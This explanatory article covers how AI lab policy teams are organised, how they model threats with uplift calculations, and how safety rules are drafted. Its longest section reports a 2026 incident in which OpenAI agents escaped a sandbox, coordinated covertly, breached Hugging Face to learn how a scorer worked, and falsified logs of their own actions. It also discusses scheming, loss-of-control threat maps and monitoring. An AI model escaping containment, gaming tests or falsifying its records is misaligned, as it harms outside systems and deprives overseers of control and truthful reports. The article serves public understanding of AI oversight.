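# Policy teams inside AI labs: how they model threats, draft safety rules and agree on best practice

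## What is a policy team inside an AI lab?

A policy team inside an AI lab is the staff who draft and apply the company's own safety rules, or who represent the company to governments. A lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Several units share the policy work and report to different executives, and the companies often change which unit does what. Both Anthropic and OpenAI changed who leads parts of this work during 2026.

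"Policy" covers two jobs. One is setting the company's own rules on which tests a new model has to pass, what protection it needs before customers can use it, and who may have its riskier features. People in this job spend their days with engineers and testers, and might write a rule that a model with a certain hacking ability may not ship without a certain protection. The other job is dealing with governments, which includes meeting legislators and their aides to argue for or against a bill. Both jobs depend on the researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, and those researchers often belong to neither group.

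### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary policy teams use belongs to a single chain of reasoning, which starts with a threat model. A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by which steps, with what help from the AI model, and how bad the result would be. Suppose staff at a lab worry that a new model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. The attackers might be a small gang with some programming skill. They would have to find a flaw in the hospital's software, get past its defences and lock its files. The AI model might help a great deal with finding the flaw but hardly at all with the other steps.

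The staff then want to know the uplift, which is how much more likely the gang is to succeed with the model than with the other tools available to it. If such gangs succeed in 5 out of 100 attempts with ordinary tools and in 15 with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model that only repeats textbook material provides almost no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

Nobody can run that experiment on real hospitals, so labs test for abilities that stand in for it. They also set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires stronger protection. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without a human directing each stage. A frontier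 safety policy is the published document in which a lab lists the dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk: filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, limits on access, and security controls that protect the model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's filters.

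Labs also use external red-teaming, in which outsiders try, with the lab's permission, to make a model or its safeguards fail. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation, private or public, that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims. Some labs write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. All of this is self-governance as long as the lab sets, interprets and enforces the rules itself, alone or by voluntary agreement with others. External rules are duties imposed by a law or a regulator, which a lab cannot change on its own.

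### Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic announced that it was expanding its Public Policy team and founding the Anthropic Institute. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took charge of the Public Policy team, which works on subjects where the company already has a position to argue, including model safety and transparency, export controls, infrastructure investment and protecting households from higher energy bills. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, took charge of the institute with the new title of Head of Public Benefit.

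The Institute took in three existing research groups. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. The Institute says it aims to tell the world what Anthropic learns while building these systems, and to listen to the people they affect. So some of the staff who look for dangerous abilities now work in a unit tasked with publishing, separate from the unit that argues the company's case to governments. Anthropic points out that the Institute has access to information that only the builders of such models have, and promises to report it candidly. Outsiders have little means of checking that promise because they lack the same access.

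The government side changed again later in the year, when Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. He leads policy, international engagement and government relationships worldwide and reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. The company's announcement does not mention Heck, so it doesn't explain how her post fits under his. To take the job, Cuéllar gave up his seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent four-person body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

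Selling to governments is another separate function. FedScoop's *Anthropic taps Microsoft, AWS alum Teresa Carlson to lead public sector work* reported that Carlson became Anthropic's first global head of public sector. An official in Washington may therefore deal with one Anthropic executive about regulation and another about government purchases.

The staff who run the Responsible Scaling Policy form a further group, and job advertisements give the best public view of what they do.

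### What the job advertisements describe

Three Anthropic job advertisements from 2024 to 2026 describe this work. The wording comes from copies on outside job boards, which may differ from the company's own postings. Advertisements also show only what an employer said it wanted.

The oldest, Anthropic's *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team*, dates from 2024, when the team was new. It gives the team three areas of work: tests that identify risks in the company's models, safety cases, and risk management and governance. Anthropic hoped to borrow methods from older fields such as nuclear security, aerospace and biosecurity, but conceded that none would be a perfect match. The governance staff were to provide "independent oversight and assurance" that the company kept its commitments. Such independence is a lot to ask of people in the same team as those who design the tests and develop the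 safeguards, and banks normally keep their auditors separate from the staff whose work they check.

Anthropic's job listing *Head of Responsible Scaling*, as it appeared on a job board in November 2025, shows that the leader's role had broadened to cover both meanings of "policy". The head makes recommendations to the company's leadership, oversees testing and policy drafting, and works with the trust and safety team on safeguards and with the security team on protecting the models. The head also builds relationships with outside testers, including those in government, and represents the policy to rivals and policymakers.

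The most detailed account of daily work is Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2026. The duties are mostly those of a compliance office:

- keep one record of every model and of the obligations that the RSP attaches to it
- move each risk report and capability report through testing, review and publication in time for the decision that needs it
- before a launch, collect the reviews from Safeguards, Security and anyone else whose review the policy requires, and raise gaps while there is still time to fix them
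- track the company's public promises, such as how often it will test
- take each revision of the policy through internal review and board approval, and then post it
- attend the meetings that decide whether a model is ready to launch, and the reviews of its system card (the public document in which a lab reports a model's tests and risks)

The manager makes sure that the people who own the policy know when a safety decision is due, but does not make the decision. Candidates need at least eight years' experience in programmes where missing a step had real consequences outside the company, and the salary is $190,000 to $235,000. Anthropic also wants "calm, sound judgment when launch timelines and safety obligations collide", so it evidently expects such conflicts, but the advertisement cannot show which takes priority in practice.

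The three texts describe roles of different ranks, so they are weak evidence of change over time. Still, the emphasis moves from creating a policy in 2024 to applying one to more frequent launches in 2026, which is roughly what one would expect if the rules had begun to constrain decisions.

### OpenAI

OpenAI divides the work more finely. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, leads the staff who deal with governments. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported three hires for American state policy: Jessica Schumer for the Northeast, Caulder Harvill-Childs for the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan for cyber defence. The company also has regional heads abroad. One of them, Sanghyun Lee, handled public policy and government engagement from Singapore for a region including Australia, Japan, Korea and India. He was leaving after six months, according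 to a single unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*.

OpenAI has staff dedicated to national security. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the US secretary of defense, leads its strategic initiatives in that field, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in November. The same month, the company gave Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, a new advisory post. Part of his job is to help OpenAI's teams understand what security agencies need, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026).

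The two jobs can overlap. In October 2024, OpenAI described a formal process in which its Product Policy and National Security teams assess each proposed national security use of its models against the company's policies and values (OpenAI, 2024). Staff who work with governments therefore help decide what governments may do with the product. This description is OpenAI's own and is two years old.

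Strategic Futures, a small team that started work in July 2026, is designed to work on both proposals for legislation and governance inside the company. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that its head, Dean Ball, had been a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He answers to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Ball described the job in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The team covers catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help to build better AI systems), the labour market, and the relationship between labs, governments and society. Ball's list of the colleagues he expected to work with is a fair guide to who has a say in policy: technical staff, the Preparedness team, the lawyers, policy staff from National Security and Global Affairs, and the executives.

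Ball also argued, as his reason for joining a lab, that labs will shape some of the most important decisions about how to govern AI and may make some of them outright, so rules inside the companies will matter more than most people realise. He was about to take the job when he wrote this, though it had been a theme of his newsletter for some time.

So far, outsiders can see the team's work mainly through its essays. In *These Parchment Barriers*, which launched the team's blog, Ball asks how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency once AI can do much of the work states depend on. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a lecture text from November, continues this theme. Both carry a note that the views are his and not OpenAI's. Advice on the company's internal rules is much less visible to the public.

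The remaining part is preparedness, OpenAI's name for the work of finding out whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how to contain it. Research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement do this work under Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In August 2026, people began disputing whether these leads still make up a team.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company, whose government affairs staff also deal with phones, app stores and advertising. In April 2025 the lab described two councils that handled its own safety reviews. A Responsibility and Safety Council examined research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and recommended safety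 measures. Both councils dealt with the lab's own conduct rather than with governments. The description predates the 2026 changes at the lab's two rivals.

### How the teams grew, and how some of them ended

Labs employed policy researchers before they had frontier safety policies. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 text model in stages because of worries about misuse, and its policy staff, including Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, studied the effects. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. These policies create ongoing work, because someone has to run the tests and track the promises. Anthropic placed its 2024 advertisement to meet that need.

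OpenAI has reorganised repeatedly. Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Brundage left in October 2024. His team, AGI Readiness, had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. OpenAI disbanded it and moved its work into other teams. On leaving, Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial.

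By spring 2025, the preparedness work had also changed hands. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had for two months led the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and was in effect heading "all of the governance work". One former employee, speaking anonymously, told the same newsletter that even insiders found it hard to tell what the company had promised and who was working on it. Anthropic's 2026 program manager is there to fill almost exactly that gap.

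The dispute of August 2026 concerns OpenAI's Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the newspaper's account, then added the denial and an admission that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment beforehand. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, noted that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cited the Financial Times as reporting that the ethics chief, the chief futurist and a safety leader had also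 recently left the company.

Both sides agree that senior staff own the work subject by subject, and nobody claims that the testing stopped. They disagree about whether anyone still coordinates all of it. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had an overview, while OpenAI answers that all the subject leads report to Jain. Having a common manager helps somewhat, but it is not the same as having a group whose whole job is the overall risk. The Hugging Face attack suggests why this matters. It combined hacking skill with models acting outside their instructions, and dividing the work by subject could leave it unclear who is responsible for such a case.

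### One release, from first tests to launch

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went from a first warning to launch in four weeks, shows the order in which these people get involved. OpenAI writes "we" in its announcements instead of naming teams, so working out who handled each step takes some inference.

The work began with testing. Over a few days in early August 2026, internal evaluations showed a large advance in Astra's hacking and programming skill, and experts gave their own assessments. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, the research lead for cybersecurity under Jain is responsible for this testing. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team and other evaluation staff would do it.

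On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, as *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained the next day. OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the threshold, but it acted because it could not show that the model fell below it. In 2025, a decision about what protection such a result required would have gone through Agarwal's group.

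OpenAI's own staff felt the consequences first, because no customer had the model yet. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Security staff have to identify those activities. OpenAI also had to explain itself in public while its top communications job was vacant. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, reported in November that the post had been empty for ten months.

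More tests followed, and on 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The designation called for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards were aimed both at people who would misuse the model and at the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features. A decision like that needs input from the testers, who know what the model can do; the safeguards staff, who know what the filters can stop; and the product staff, who know which customers are waiting.

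On 3 September OpenAI launched the model and published its *Safety overview* (2026). Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At Anthropic, the program manager would have received every review by this point, and the system card would be ready. The findings in this sequence are OpenAI's, and Axios reported them without testing the model.

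Two days after the launch, Curi reported that MacLellan had been appointed to handle cyber defence policy in the states, where legislators were under pressure to respond to the same kind of capability the testers had found in August.

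## How does a team model threats?

The "Critical" threshold that GPT-6 Astra reached in September came at the end of a long piece of reasoning. Before anyone can write a threshold, staff have to decide which harm worries them, who would cause it, and what stops that person now. The reasoning usually runs in this order:

1. Choose a harm and describe it narrowly. "Cyber attacks" is too broad; "criminals lock the records of a large hospital for a week" will do.
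2. Name the actor, which may be a person, a group, a state or the AI model itself, and say what skill, money and patience it has.
3. List the steps between that actor and the harm.
4. Find the step that stops most such actors today.
5. Ask how much uplift the model gives at that step.
6. Estimate how often the harm would then happen and how bad it would be.
7. Set the capability threshold where the risk becomes unacceptable, and design a test that shows whether a model has reached it.

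The list of harms is usually short. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* it includes cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

A threat model depends heavily on which actor the team has in mind. A lone amateur can learn a lot from a patient explanation of textbook material. A government laboratory may already employ experts in the field, so a model would add to the risk only if its help went beyond what they could do themselves. Anthropic was already watching for CBRN harms, but in March 2025 it added a separate threshold to account for moderately resourced states, which applies to models that could substantially help their weapons programmes.

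Listing the steps of an attack takes people who know the field. Anthropic's *Evaluations Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, a job advertisement from about 2024, asked the manager to improve the company's threat modelling with the Frontier Red Team and to run workshops with internal and external experts. A software engineer can test whether a model finds flaws in hospital systems but is unlikely to know how gangs choose their victims or collect a ransom, and the attack may well fail at those steps.

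Finding the limiting step matters because help with the other steps adds little. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed 90% of the time at each of four steps but only 0.15% of the time at the fifth. About one attempt in 1,000 then succeeds. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise the overall success rate by only about half, while one that raised the hard step's rate to 1.5% would raise the overall rate tenfold. A model's alarming answer about an easy step is therefore weak evidence of danger.

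The baseline for uplift also changes, because the attacker's other tools include AI models that anyone can download. As these improve, a lab's newest model may provide less extra help even while the total danger grows, and a team that looks only at uplift can miss the growing danger.

Senior staff must approve a threshold before it binds anyone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level below "Critical", and OpenAI deploys a model that reaches "High" only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, as Astra did, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

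Tests can make a model look weaker than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt. It thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. Tests can also become inconclusive. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and conceded that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

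### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a deliberate attack would do $50 billion of damage. Two thousand people want to carry it out, 1% of them try in any given year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. That makes 20 attempts and 0.02 successes a year, or one success every 50 years on average. The expected loss is $1 billion a year.

Now suppose a lab releases a model that makes an attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The expected loss rises by $400 million, to $1.4 billion a year, although most years still pass without any attack.

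Suppose instead that the attack has five necessary steps and that the model multiplies the chance of completing each one by 1.4, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is then multiplied by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

| | No model | Success 1.4 times as likely | Each of five steps 1.4 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.54% |
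| Successful attacks a year | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| Average gap between attacks | 50 years | 36 years | 9 years |
| Expected loss a year | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | $5.4 billion |

Whether help compounds like this matters more than the exact size of the factor. Help can't compound at steps where people already succeed nearly every time, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. The model may also change the number of attempts. If it makes the attack look feasible and twice as many people try, the loss doubles even if nobody becomes more skilful.

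The same calculation can include safeguards. If filters and account bans kept nine in ten attackers from getting any help, the average factor would fall from 1.4 to 1.04, and the model would add $40 million a year instead of $400 million. In this calculation, a threshold is the most the model may add before the lab must have such safeguards in place.

Expected loss doesn't show how bad a single event could be, which most people care about. Petty fraud that costs $1 billion every year has the same expected loss as a one-in-50 annual chance of a $50 billion disaster, but a society can absorb the fraud much more easily. Teams therefore have to look at severity separately, and labs reserve their strictest rules for the worst outcomes, even very unlikely ones.

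### What a trial can tell a threat modeller

A randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026 provides an experimental counterpart to the factor of 1.4. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biological laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others with only ordinary internet resources. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but so few finished that it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

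Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made success at a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a lower chance of success with AI and a chance more than twice as high. They worked out this estimate after the study, so it deserves less trust than a comparison they had committed to beforehand.

The result is still useful to a threat modeller. Fluent instructions did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025, and a tenfold gain per task looks very unlikely. The result is also some evidence against the idea that modest gains at each step easily multiply into a large one. If a factor of 1.4 had applied independently at just three steps, completion would have risen from 6.6% to about 18%. That would be about 14 people in a group of that size, but only about four finished.

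The trial did not cover the models of 2026, trained scientists, organised teams, or the parts of a plan that happen outside a laboratory. Its volunteers also lacked the motive, and perhaps the months of time, that a determined attacker would have. The result of "no clear difference" therefore does not show that current models are harmless, and the figure of 1.4 is too uncertain to enter in a risk model as an established fact.

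The trial's interval gives a wide range of expected losses in the invented example. If the factor applies once, the expected loss is between $0.74 billion and $2.62 billion a year. If it applies at all five steps, the loss ranges from about $0.2 billion to more than $120 billion a year.

### Are the figures only guesses?

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has built much more detailed models of this type, mainly for cyber attacks. Its researchers split a scenario into quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success at each stage. They first estimate these quantities for a world without AI. Experts then judge how far an AI model with a given score on certain tests would shift each one, and the researchers use a simulation to combine the estimated ranges into a spread of possible losses. Labs have begun to promise figures too. Version 3.0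 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic says quantify risk across all its deployed models.

One objection to these estimates is that their inputs are guesses. No one knows how many people want to cause a catastrophe, and attacks that have never succeeded provide no success rate. When a team multiplies several guesses, the errors compound, but the result looks exact. A company with a launch date to meet can also choose, perhaps without noticing, inputs that make the risk look acceptable.

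Those who favour numbers reply that a threshold written in words relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Someone who writes that a model must not give novices "significant" help is already making assumptions about how many novices there are and how far they get alone. Colleagues can dispute those assumptions more easily once they are written as numbers. The calculation also shows which unknown matters most. In the invented example, the answer changes nearly fourfold depending on whether help compounds, while a 20% error in the number of people with a motive changes it by only 20%, so an experiment on compounding would be far more useful than a better estimate of that number.

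This reply is convincing when the aim is to compare risks or decide what to study next. It is much less convincing as support for a claim that the total risk is acceptably low, because a range from $0.2 billion to $120 billion could support almost any decision.

### Correcting a threshold

A threshold can stop matching the harm it represents. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 26 May 2026, changed the threshold for the production of novel chemical and biological weapons, in the company's words, "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic had evidently concluded that the old wording did not pick out quite the models it was worried about. Wording that is too narrow lets a dangerous model through, while wording that is too broad triggers expensive safeguards for models that add little danger, and staff come to regard it as a formality.

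Anthropic's changelog gives the aim of this revision in one line, without the evidence or argument behind it. The company also publishes a marked-up copy, so outsiders can compare the two wordings and judge whether the rule became stricter or looser. This comparison is worth making after any such change, because a lab that wanted to relax a rule before an awkward launch could describe the change in the same terms. The changelog contains no sign that Anthropic had such a motive.

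Anthropic had corrected its description of one threshold the previous month. Version 3.0 described the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers told Anthropic that parts of that version needed clarifying, and this phrase could mean either that the overall abilities of AI systems advance twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Version 3.1 specified the overall pace of progress. A model could double the output of Anthropic's researchers without reaching that threshold, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

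### When the model is the actor

All these examples concern misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In a loss of control, the harm comes from the model's own actions. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, uses the term for a situation in which humans no longer control a system and its impacts. Its June 2026 paper, *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*, lays out how this could happen when a lab uses AI to do its own AI research. The main fear is that a system with goals its developer did not intend could pass them on to its successors.

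Apollo Research's map applies only when an AI system meets three conditions. The system must be working on AI research and development. It must be capable enough to take the actions along the path, though Apollo does not assume that it does so perfectly or unnoticed. It must also be misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning to pursue the wrong goals covertly. The map covers only paths on which the AI system itself carries out the harmful steps.

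The seven steps still work for such a case, but several of the quantities change their meaning. A team has to ask under what conditions a model tries something it shouldn't, because it can't count how many models have a motive, and the answer may vary from one task to the next. Attempts are plentiful, because a lab can start thousands of copies in a day. The limiting step also changes, because a model inside a lab already has computers and needs no money or accomplices. It is stopped by a lack of ability, a barrier that holds, or a person who notices in time. Uplift doesn't apply, since it compares people who have the model with people who don't. Filters on customers' requests have little use when no customer has asked for anything.

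Scheming is also harder to test for, because a scheming system would by definition conceal its intentions, whereas a novice in a laboratory trial has no reason to fail on purpose. Apollo considers it plausible that a lab could deploy such a system without knowing it.

Researchers also disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposed three degrees, called deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. According to Apollo Research's summary, the proposal followed a finding that earlier definitions conflicted. Some require only that people lose reliable oversight of a system, while others require that no clear way back remains. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, offers policymakers five warning levels, the lowest of which means that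 nobody has observed any indicator in research, testing or live use.

OpenAI lost control of its models in July 2026 under the looser definitions, but not under the strictest, because its staff were able to shut them down.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous work, since a model that refuses a task reveals little about its ability. The main protection left was the sandbox, an isolated set of computers meant to keep the models from doing harm outside it. OpenAI left the usual guardrails off because it assumed the models would stay in the sandbox, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

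OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists the risks that the controls were meant to address: models sending unauthorised traffic out of the sandbox, models reaching forbidden sites, and staff being unable to see what a model did on the network. The company says it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. It also intended the agents (copies of a model that use tools to work through a task by themselves) to have no contact with one another. In effect, its threat model covered a single agent, acting alone, that tried to get out of the sandbox directly.

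METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR found that agents assigned one another work, and that some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gain information for the rest. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, where they obtained credentials and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private code repositories.

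No person had told them to do this. The agents were trying to pass a test, and part of it may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to join in when their task was harder and when they had more time to work on it.

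METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many agents had already worked out an answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved the agents' scores.

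The agents' motive is probably the most instructive part for threat modelling. An ordinary goal that they could not reach by permitted means was enough, without any hostile one. Apollo's map only partly covers these agents, because they were being tested rather than doing AI research. Some of their conduct was still covert. METR found that agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. Other agents came across the messages and declined to take part, so a threat modeller cannot treat even copies of one model as a single actor with fixed intentions.

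OpenAI's capability thresholds helped little. An internal prototype did most of the damage, and the rules that apply at launch did not cover it because the company never meant to release it. The requirement for safeguards during development did not yet apply to any of the models involved, because OpenAI designated its first Critical model only in September.

OpenAI had evidence against its assumptions weeks earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own account, reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using such a board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders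 found that agents had taken over a shared internal service. They removed the access, and the evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board or what it implied. According to The Decoder, one employee told TIME anonymously that models had broken out of sandboxes before.

Different people at OpenAI therefore each knew some of the facts that showed the threat model was wrong, but nobody combined those facts in time to revise it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

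Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the planned remedies, and it could redact confidential material. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. OpenAI's account of how many agents were involved and how they behaved therefore has some independent support, but the story of the missed warnings rests on the company's word. That story is easier to believe because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

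### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main conclusion was that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds linearly or is limited by the attention of a few people. This weakens a central part of the method, because looking for a limiting step assumes an actor who must get past one obstacle at a time. If, to use invented figures again, each of 700 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of passing a given barrier, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 50%, and one success would be enough if that agent could tell the others how it got through.

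OpenAI also concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone. It is rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that any single part may fail, with several independent barriers and much less access to the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. This rule applies whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). These monitors were not running on the July evaluations. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task is broken or impossible. It paused some training while it made these changes.

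OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting sandboxing as one of several protections, alongside alignment training, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring.

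To test whether its new monitoring system would have helped, OpenAI ran it on the recorded activity from July. In this test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported.

The replay probably makes the system look better than it is. OpenAI says that while studying the incident it used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the monitor should do well on the same events. An alert also does not stop anything by itself. On 27 June one went off and the evaluation continued. The 30-minute rule addresses that weakness, but a replay cannot show whether tired staff would follow it at night.

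An unplanned case in September provides somewhat better evidence. The isolation failed again and a model in training reached the live internet, but the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's summary of OpenAI's account.

METR has documented dozens of incidents of the same general type across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log them systematically and to investigate the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers, to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. These logs would give threat modellers a first estimate of how often models try to get past their limits, which they currently have to guess.

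## How does a proposal become a company rule?

It took the attack on Hugging Face to produce OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Most rules start with something smaller, and a proposal usually goes through these stages:

1. Somebody finds a problem, through a test, an incident, a complaint or a check on whether the company keeps its existing rules.
2. The staff who own the safety policy draft a change.
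3. Research, security, legal and product staff comment on the draft.
4. Executives accept, amend or reject it.
5. The board approves it, if the lab's procedure calls for that.
6. The company publishes it.
7. Somebody tracks whether people follow it.

Outsiders see the published rule and sometimes the problem behind it, but almost never the drafts in between.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late, which had let its testers improve their methods. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. This explanation is believable because the delay was trivial and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, although a critic could say that Anthropic relaxed the deadline because it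 had missed it.

Different departments catch different faults in a draft. Researchers know whether a test measures what the rule assumes it measures, and security staff know whether they can build the controls the rule requires. Lawyers look for promises the company might break, and product staff know what customers would lose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the comment stage for Risk Reports. Subject experts write the report, colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The executives who approve the report also receive the comments, and the board later receives the internal ones. Sharing the comments is sensible because a revised draft can hide the fact that anyone objected.

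It is less clear who drafts the rules at OpenAI. Its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document, but people now dispute whether that team still exists.

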